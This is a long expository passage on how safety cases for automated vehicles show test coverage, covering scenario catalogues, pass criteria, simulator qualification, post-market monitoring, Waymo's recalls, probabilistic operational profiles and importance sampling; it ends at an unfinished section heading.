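A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so that a team can run it as a test. The table allows 7 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 1,400 concrete scenarios. In one, the automated vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h when a car travelling at 70 km/h enters its lane 20 m ahead, moving sideways at 1 m/s.

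The EU regulation measures the urgency of such a situation by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A difference of 30 km/h is 8.3 m/s, so here the time to collision is 20/8.3, or 2.4 seconds. To avoid a crash by braking, the automated vehicle has to lose the whole difference in speed before it closes the gap. If the difference is *v*, the system takes *t* seconds to react and it then brakes at *a*, the smallest safe gap is

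*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the system reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs a gap of 4.2 + 4.3 = 8.5 m and can easily avoid this crash. If the other car is 40 km/h slower, the system needs 13.3 m. A test with a gap of 10 m then ends in a collision if the system starts to react only when the car enters its lane. The EU's requirement to anticipate matters because a system that noticed the car drifting towards the lane marking could start braking earlier.

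### The coverage argument as a tree of claims

A safety case usually has the form of a tree, with one main claim at the top and supporting claims below it. Manufacturers choose their own structure. For coverage, the top claim might be that the tests and later monitoring deal adequately with the conditions the vehicle will meet. It depends on six others:

| Claim | Usual evidence | What would defeat it |
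|---|---|---|
| The ODD is described fully | Road surveys, weather records, expert review | A condition that affects the driving and is missing from the description |
| The scenario catalogue represents the ODD | Recorded traffic, crash databases | A dangerous manoeuvre that matches no entry |
| The sampled values suffice | Coverage figures, extra tests near known failures | A failure between two tested values |
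| The pass criteria are right | Data on careful human drivers, traffic law | A "pass" that a careful driver would call dangerous |
| The simulator is credible | The same tests run in simulation and on a track | A test with different results in each |
| Monitoring will find what was missed | Incident reports, records of near misses | A failure that nobody reports, or that comes to light too late |

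Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for a gap in the evidence for another. A million simulated cut-ins are very weak evidence if the simulator models the sensors inaccurately. Monitoring is a partial exception, since its purpose is to catch mistakes in the other five claims.

The EU regulation lists conditions that a system must be able to recognise, including rain, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road. A manufacturer could describe all of these precisely and still leave out local driving habits. If motorcyclists in a city often swerve between lanes at a sideways speed of 3 m/s, the cut-in table above doesn't cover them, because it stops at 2 m/s.

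A failure can also occur between two tested values. When the other car is 40 km/h slower, a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs a gap of 13.3 m, and one that reacts in 0.6 seconds needs 14.4 m. Both crash at 10 m and stop in time at 15 m, so the tests in the table cannot distinguish them, even though only the 0.6-second system would crash at 14 m. When the result changes between two tested values, testers should add tests between them.

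### Measuring which scenarios the tests contain

One way to measure coverage is to count cells, as for collision avoidance, but the percentage can mislead because most cells are easy. With the half-second reaction time, braking fails to prevent a crash in only 84 of the 1,400 cut-in tests, so a team could skip all 84 and still report 94% coverage. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, GUARD, that avoids the grid by using a statistical model to partition the ranges instead of cutting them into fixed steps.

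Another way is to count the kinds of event in recordings of real driving. Somebody has to label the recordings first, and Yildiz and colleagues estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. At 10 minutes each, their collection of 90,000 scenes would take 15,000 hours. SCOUT is their attempt to automate the labelling.

The researchers, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, took scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from Nuro's fleet. They used 68 types of traffic conflict from an American study of human drivers, such as a car turning across another's path. They then trained two models in turn:

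1. They fine-tuned a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes. It looks at a few still frames from a scene and answers yes or no for each type of conflict.
2. This model labelled another 80,000 scenes, and the researchers used those labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller network. SCOUT does not look at the images. It reads the internal representation that the vehicle's own perception software has already computed.

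On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events that are detected. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, while the larger model took 69.4 seconds. SCOUT detected 85% of conflicts between vehicles travelling in the same direction, such as cut-ins, but only 72% of those in which a vehicle was turning.

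These scores are less reassuring than they look because a mostly automated program, designed by experts, produced the reference labels that the paper calls human. The scores therefore largely measure how well two programs agree. The paper also reports how accurate the labels are, but not how well the 90,000 scenes cover the 68 types.

False detections are a particular problem for rare events. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and a labelling program wrongly reports it in one in 1,000. In 90,000 scenes there would be about 9 real examples and 90 false ones. Even with no real examples, the program would still mark the type as covered. People would have to check the rare detections by hand, which is feasible when there are about a hundred.

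SCOUT's input creates another weakness. If the vehicle's perception software misses a motorcyclist, the representation that SCOUT reads may not contain them either. SCOUT could then miss the same events as the system under test, which are the ones a safety case most needs to include. An independent camera or a human check of randomly chosen scenes would give better evidence on this point. The study also left out single-vehicle conflicts, such as running off the road, so covering its 68 types well would not amount to covering an ODD.

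### Deciding what counts as a pass

A test needs a pass criterion as well as a set of conditions. "No collision" is too strict when a cut-in makes a collision unavoidable, and too lenient when the vehicle stops within centimetres of the other car. The UN rules use a competent and careful driver as the standard, but the manufacturer has to turn that standard into numbers.

The numbers chosen for the reference driver can change the result. If a car cuts in 15 m ahead and is 30 km/h slower, a reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12.7 m and avoids the crash, but one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 16.8 m and crashes. An automated vehicle that crashes in this test fails when compared with the quicker driver, but a manufacturer that had chosen the slower driver could call the crash unavoidable.

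Officials are drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules. A proposed text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers compare the system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour more directly, or combine approaches. No approach is presumed better, but each manufacturer should explain its choice. This flexibility makes sense for vehicles as different as a city taxi and a motorway lorry. However, two manufacturers may both claim that their systems perform as well as a careful driver and mean different things by it. To compare the systems, an assessor would have to test both against the same criterion.

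According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a paper in September 2026 listing requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the regulation's assessment section.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

Much of the testing takes place in simulation, because it can repeat dangerous cut-ins thousands of times without risk. But small errors in the simulator can matter. If it leaves out a tenth of a second of sensor delay, it underestimates the gap the vehicle needs by 1.1 m at a speed difference of 40 km/h. A vehicle that avoids a collision in simulation when another car cuts in 14 m ahead would then crash on the road.

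In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging whether a simulator is good enough to support safety claims. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the method qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

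For the cut-in, testers could gather evidence of performance by running the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then comparing when the vehicle starts to brake and how close it gets to the other vehicle. Evidence about development could include records of each change to the sensor model and the checks that followed. Usage matters because a simulator can be accurate on dry roads but wrong about spray from a lorry. Testers who validated it only in dry weather should not use it to support a claim about heavy rain.

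The ISO standard can support an application under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements. It may also need updating. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve welcomed it but said he hoped to see it extended to the latest simulation methods. A qualified simulator runs only the scenarios that testers give it, so the standard cannot make up for scenarios missing from their catalogue.

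### Whether monitoring moves the risk onto the public

Regulators accept that some failures will appear only after approval. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) studies the EU regulation and objects that its combination of road testing and surveillance after sale removes the boundary between testing and deployment. He argues that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties, and that authorities and manufacturers instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the market, which makes the public subjects of an experiment with no clear end.

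His criticism seems to apply at least as strongly to the UN rules, which rely more on monitoring than on fixed tests. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist next to an automated vehicle has not chosen to use it.

The regulators' case starts from the limits of testing before release. A new fleet cannot drive enough miles to prove its safety statistically, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, so a regulator that waited for certainty would never approve anything. The EU regulation cites the complexity of automated driving as the reason for requesting documentation from manufacturers on top of performance tests, and specifies what they must report once the vehicles are in use. Monitoring vehicles in use also supplies evidence that test tracks cannot. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes the purpose of monitoring as validating the assumptions in the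 safety case and identifying where something needs fixing. For example, if a manufacturer assumed that very close cut-ins happen once in 10,000 miles and its vehicles meet one every 1,000 miles, it learns that its safety case rests on a wrong assumption about traffic. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, which is a more modest claim than that the technology has been proven.

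Some uncertainty has to remain at approval, but regulators can control how many people it affects. Suppose an undiscovered fault causes one crash per million miles, each vehicle drives 100 miles a day, and engineers need 30 days to find and fix the fault after the first crash. In that time, a fleet of 100 vehicles would have 0.3 further crashes on average, and a fleet of 10,000 would have 30. Limiting the number of vehicles during the first months of use therefore reduces the harm from a fault that testing missed. The EU has just removed such a limit for automated parking, where speeds are very low. The UN rules also require that vehicles support remote termination, which disables the system until someone restores its authorisation. If used promptly, it could prevent most of the 30 crashes in the larger fleet.

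Monitoring works only if the data reveal the fault. If an automated vehicle fails to brake for a car that cuts in and the other driver swerves away, there may be no collision or emergency manoeuvre to report. Indicators of near misses could help. In a presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission describes tests of two such indicators on data that include 1,402 crashes from the American study of human drivers. When a crash and a stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and the time to collision does so 83% of the time. These results suggest that the indicators are useful for choosing which recordings to examine, but they do not show that either indicator would give a warning before a crash, and automated vehicles may crash in different ways from human drivers.

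### Who can check the argument

The value of a safety case depends on how well it is scrutinized, and under Regulation 185 one authority's assessment can allow a vehicle to be sold in many countries. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. In countries such as Canada, manufacturers certify their own compliance, so no authority has to approve the safety case before sale.

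The public may learn little about how a regulator assessed a vehicle's safety, as a recent European approval shows. In April 2026 the Dutch road regulator RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW will not explain why it considers the system safe or how it evaluated it, because it says this would reveal commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW states that it ran its own extensive tests on tracks and public roads and did not rely on Tesla's statistics, which Reuters had reported to be inflated. It has not said how it measured safety in those tests.

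Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the new UN rules for automated driving do not cover it. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers driver control assistance systems. According to its text on EUR-Lex, these systems assist but do not replace the driver, who remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. The approval therefore involved a different safety question and does not show how RDW would handle a safety case under Regulation 185.

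But the same conflict over confidentiality could easily arise there. Bennett Jones's summary lists giving the safety case to regulators among the main duties, but not publishing it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full safety case may describe software that competitors would like to copy. However, lawyers who specialise in European vehicle safety told Reuters that RDW withholds far too much. A manufacturer could publish its ODD, its scenario catalogue, the ranges it sampled and its pass criteria without revealing how the software works. A cycling group could then check whether the catalogue includes a motorcyclist who swerves across at 3 m/s, which it cannot do from an approval certificate.

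## Waymo's recalls after failures on public roads

Outsiders rarely see a manufacturer's safety case, but in the United States anyone can read its recall filings. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. A software recall usually means an update, and the cars often stay in service. In the filings, Waymo describes what went wrong, sometimes in detail, but says very little about what it had tested beforehand.

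### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 is useful for thinking about such failures because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system, as designed, cannot handle a situation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

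| | Known scenarios | Unknown scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Developers reduce the risk and verify the result | Developers search for these, for example with randomly varied simulations |
| Not hazardous | The system already copes | The system would cope, but nobody has checked |

If nobody at a company has thought about chains hung across car park exits, and its cars do not brake for them, that scenario is unknown and hazardous. If a simulation or test drive then produces a collision, the scenario becomes known but is still hazardous. Engineers look for the triggering condition, the circumstances that expose the weakness, such as a thin chain against a dark background. Once they have improved the software and the car passes new tests, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so developers have to argue from their test results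 that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

An update may also make a car dangerous in a situation it used to handle, and the developers will keep treating that situation as safe until they retest it or there is an incident on the road.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, 17 of them crashes, according to its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and some had apparently disobeyed traffic signs or signals. NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several cars had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

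A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had asked about seven, which happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo attributes the 16 collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but does not say how many it attributes to each.

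Waymo released the fix on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, before the recall. The company states that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figures. The last collision happened on 11 December, and the filing does not show whether that car had the new software. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

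Waymo also states that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA's investigation began in May 2024. It does not say when it found the problem, or whether a test or a collision revealed it. Because Waymo does not report how often its cars met gates without hitting them, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the filing.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025 a television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one in Atlanta, and NHTSA began an investigation the next month. NHTSA official Topka wrote in an email to Waymo that the Austin school district had documented 19 such violations by late November (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving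 cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of its software. The cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

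The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses. Waymo installed an urgent fix between 5 and 17 November. The company links 12 police citations to the fault, but no collisions. Monitoring of cars in use, which the new UN rules require, caught the problem, but about six weeks passed between the first known case and the start of the fix.

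The August release may not have caused every violation. Engineers noticed a rise in violations, which suggests that some had happened before the release. NHTSA also thought earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven.

The filing mentions "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe any tests of the August release. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for its tests and simulations of this behaviour and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Those numbers matter because a reasonable amount of testing can miss a fault like this. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose there are 2,000, and the fault appears in one in every 1,000. The fleet would then fail about twice a week. If testers had run 300 encounters before the release, chosen at random from real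 ones, the chance of seeing no failure would have been 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The recall therefore does not show that Waymo never tested its cars with school buses.

Violations continued after the fix. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one of them in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

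The car might have passed a test of the driving software alone up to the point when the remote assistant replied, because it stopped and asked for help. To find the failure, testers would have had to treat the assistant as part of the system and include wrong answers among the test conditions.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

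### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed but kept going. The flood carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The recall report does not list that incident, but the report covers only higher-speed roads, and the incident may have happened on a slower street.

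The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix. This restriction narrows the operational design domain (ODD) and protects passengers only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood.

Freeway construction has been harder to handle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other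 hazards. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detects a possible one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars failed to identify lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed area on 9 November. The Straits Times reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways and that the company stopped freeway service nationwide (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events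 in this second recall.

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the road ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not kept applying the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight.

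### Which gap each failure reveals

A coverage claim can fail because the description of deployment conditions omits one, because testers skip a listed condition, or because their tests do not reveal the failure. The public evidence on each recall narrows down these explanations, but rarely to one.

| Failure | Evidence about what was known | Gap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | Waymo had identified the hazard by May 2024 | Any of the three for the first collisions |
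| School buses after the August release | The software already had features for school buses | Skipped after the update, or tested without revealing the fault |
| School bus in January 2026 | The car stopped, and a remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Any of the three |
| Flooded road | The software could detect floodwater | Skipped at higher speeds, or tested without revealing the fault |
| Closed freeway lanes | NHTSA had named construction zones in 2024 | Some kinds of closure skipped, or tests that missed the failure |
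| Hidden police officer | The car obeyed the first signal | Loss of sight omitted or skipped, or tests that missed the failure |

Some of the later gate collisions may not be evidence of a testing gap. Once Waymo had identified the hazard, it accepted a known risk by keeping the cars on the road while it worked on a fix.

NHTSA's June 2024 letter named construction zones and people directing traffic almost two years before the 2026 failures, so both were already known. But an entry such as "officer directing traffic" is too broad to guarantee a useful test. A car could pass every test in which the officer stays visible and still fail when a passing lorry blocks its view.

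### Why mileage cannot settle the matter

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA figures cited by NPR. That is well short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's 2016 calculation requires. Even if Waymo's first 100 million miles had involved no deaths, they would support only the claim that its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, an upper limit nearly three times the human rate of 1.09.

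Waymo also changes the software as the miles accumulate. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. At two million miles a week, that is 14 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would only support a claim that the death rate is below about 21 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the human figure. Most of the software carries over between releases, so earlier miles still provide some evidence about a new one, but the school bus fault shows that an update can remove a skill those miles seemed to establish.

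Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the record on them is more informative. In June 2026, Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* cited Waymo's safety page, which reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, but NPR noted in 2025 that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars reduce serious crashes overall where they operate.

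The overall crash record is weak evidence about any one rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them near a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars have eight over the same distance. If five of those eight were near stopped school buses, the cars would be five times as dangerous as human drivers there, but they would still have 92% fewer serious crashes overall. The known violations after the August release would not have changed the crash record, because none ended in a collision.

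Comparisons with a human driver also depend on the situation from which they start. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while an attentive human driver in Waymo's model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts the car and the modelled driver in the same situation, but a careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

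### Asking language models for unusual scenarios

Waiting for rare situations to occur on the road is slow and dangerous, so researchers have begun using language models to generate them. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York built a system that does this on a laptop. A language model takes the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, then proposes a scenario, such as a layout of obstacles. A second model criticises the proposal so that the system can refine it. A simulator then runs the scenario and measures the result. If the scenario is an edge case, the system generates similar ones; otherwise, it tries something different. Finally, it groups the results to identify which conditions trigger failures.

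The researchers report that using language models to search a simulator finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. That supports the approach, but it does not establish that the failures would happen to a real machine. A team could test this by reproducing them on physical hardware. It could also give the models only information from before a known failure and see whether they propose it. Waymo's recalls would make a good test set, as long as the models' training data ended before the news reports about them.

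The proposals also depend on the descriptions the model receives. If these leave out the remote assistant, the model has little reason to propose a case in which the assistant gives a wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues define edge cases as rare situations at the boundaries of a system's ODD. Stopped school buses are common for a fleet that meets thousands every week, so repeating ordinary bus encounters after each software release might have been a better way to catch the August fault than searching for strange ones.

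## Describing operating conditions by their probability

A scenario catalogue can list stopped school buses and chains across car park exits without showing how often cars encounter them. An operational profile adds those frequencies, which testers can use to weight results and decide where to focus their effort. The profile depends on who uses the system. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on a harder one. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With those proportions reversed, about 59% would be correct.

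### A probability for every cell

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a September 2026 report by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the German company ITPower Solutions, proposes a way to build a profile for a complex operational design domain (ODD). The method starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties. Wiesbrock's example is a self-driving train, so his ontology includes tracks, signals, weather, stations and roads that cross the line. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. A cell is a combination of one class from every property, and the aim is to assign a probability to each cell.

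Because millions of probabilities are too many to enter by hand, the modeller enters how often each class occurs on its own, using sources such as weather records, and then describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies rule out a combination, such as snow in warm weather. Others describe a tendency, such as gentler curves on high-speed lines, and a noise setting controls how closely the conditions follow the tendency. Software then assigns each combination a probability, so that the probabilities match all the separate frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as possible.

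Suppose it is cold half the time and snows 10% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, it would snow in warm weather 5% of the time. Once the modeller forbids that combination, only one set of probabilities fits:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Looser dependencies leave much more room for error. If there is fog 5% of the time and a low sun 20% of the time, the two could coincide anywhere from never to 5% of the time, and assuming independence would give 1%. A modeller who knows exactly how often each condition occurs can therefore still be badly wrong about how often they occur together, and the tests of clothing and street lighting showed that combinations matter.

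To draw a test, the software picks a type of railway line according to its frequency, then track sections that suit that type, and so on through the model. It then replaces each class with a value from it, so "fast", covering 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. Drawing values evenly within a class is safe only if the system is about equally likely to fail at any value in that class. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until this holds, but admits that testers can hardly do so systematically.

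Because these tests follow the profile, testers can use standard statistics to calculate how many they need. Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails half as often as this limit would pass them all only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures. If testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a system with half the limit's failure rate and a 5% risk of passing one exactly at the limit, they need about 315,000 tests.

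The railway example shows that one person can write down such a model and draw plausible scenes from it, with a train, signals, a station and two cars on crossing roads. Whether the probabilities are right remains open, since Wiesbrock often assumes that all classes are equally likely to keep the example simple, and his cars do not slow down as they approach the railway. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough probability models worked better than choosing combinations systematically. The research project AI-LOK used a rudimentary version of the method to prepare tests for an object detector, but a detailed trial on a concrete AI system is still to come.

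### Deriving the conditions from recordings

Wiesbrock's method relies on people to describe the ODD first. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recordings instead. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude, speed and time to closest approach, becomes an anchor point whose influence fades with distance. A new state gets a score between 0 and 1:

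score = 1 − Π (1 − influence of each anchor point)

If two anchor points have influences of 0.6 and 0.5 on a state, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it should exclude no more than a chosen share of genuine states. If engineers know of states outside the ODD, the program shrinks the influence of nearby anchor points until those states score low.

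The researchers tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, where they already knew the ODD. They allowed the threshold to exclude 10% of genuine states.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted test states that were inside the ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Test states inside the ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

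The method rarely accepted a state it should have rejected, but it missed about half of the states it should have accepted, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. Half of the million test states were slight variations on recorded ones, so the method probably recovered an even smaller share of the whole ODD.

The method did much better than simply drawing a convex hull (the tightest shape without hollows) around the data. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical recordings, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points there. The method accepted 4%, or 0.6% once they had supplied examples from the region as states to exclude.

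The resulting boundary doesn't show how often each state occurred, because Christensen and colleagues merge repeated recordings of the same state before drawing it. A state that occurred 10,000 times has no more effect than one that occurred once. They keep the counts as separate evidence, which an engineer would need to build an operational profile. They acknowledge that the boundary includes dangerous states that were recorded and excludes legitimate ones that were not. They offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge, which seems right given how much of a known ODD it misses.

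### Dividing tests by frequency and severity

Once testers have listed the conditions and their frequencies, they still have to decide how many tests to give each condition. Suppose they can run 1,000 tests of a train's obstacle detector. A failure when nobody is on the track causes an unnecessary stop, but a failure when a person is on the track means the train may hit them, which the testers count as 1,000 times as bad.

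| Condition | Frequency | Severity of a failure | Tests if divided equally | Tests in proportion to use | Tests by frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear track | 90% | 1 | 333 | 900 | 450 |
| Object beside the track | 9.9% | 1 | 333 | 99 | 50 |
| Person on the track | 0.1% | 1,000 | 334 | 1 | 500 |

Covering every cell is based on dividing tests equally, which works well with three conditions. With ten million cells, most of the tests would go to combinations that may never occur. Testing in proportion to use avoids this waste, but then only one test includes a person on the track. A detector that missed one person in ten would pass that test 90% of the time.

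Multiplying frequency by severity assigns half the tests to the conditions where a failure would do the most harm. But the weight of 1,000 is a judgement, and a single total lets a reduction in trivial failures offset an increase in fatal ones. Setting separate limits for failures of different severity prevents this. In an invented example of a customer-support chatbot, Zhao accepts the system only if testers can be 95% confident that serious failures (level 3 or above on a severity scale) occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations.

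Separate limits also matter when a system treats groups of people differently. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the groups are the same size, the average miss rate is about one in 100 million. The detector could meet an overall limit of that size while being 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned person.

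A reasonable compromise is to put a few tests in every cell that can plausibly occur and allocate the rest according to frequency and severity. The share of failed tests then no longer equals the failure rate in use, so testers have to correct for this allocation.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction. Testers deliberately run rare conditions more often than they occur, then give each result a weight:

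weight = frequency in use / frequency in the tests

In the railway example, a person is on the track in 0.001 of cases but in half of the 1,000 tests, so each of those results has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The other results have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Suppose the detector fails ten of the 500 tests with a person and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 1%, but the estimated failure rate in use is

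(10 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

Sampling tests in proportion to use would require 500,000 tests to produce ten such failures on average. Under the severity weights in the table, these rare failures do as much total harm as unnecessary stops that occur in 2% of all cases.

Any error in the assumed frequency passes straight through to the estimate:

| True frequency of a person on the track | Estimated failure rate in use |
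|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000, as assumed | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 in 100,000 |

Sampling error matters less here. With ten failures in 500 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate under this condition puts the overall estimate between about 1 and 4 in 100,000. Running more tests would narrow that range but would not correct an error in the condition's estimated frequency.

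The 500 tests without a person are a bigger weakness. The detector passed them all, but 500 passes only support a failure rate below 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000. The estimate of 2 in 100,000 is unbiased, but these tests cannot show that the overall failure rate is anywhere near that low. Showing that would take about 150,000 tests without a failure in ordinary conditions, or other strong evidence that the detector rarely fails in them.

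Importance sampling thus works best when testers already know where the failures are. Some methods learn where to sample, but in an example with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that such a method can easily overlook one and then give a biased estimate.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

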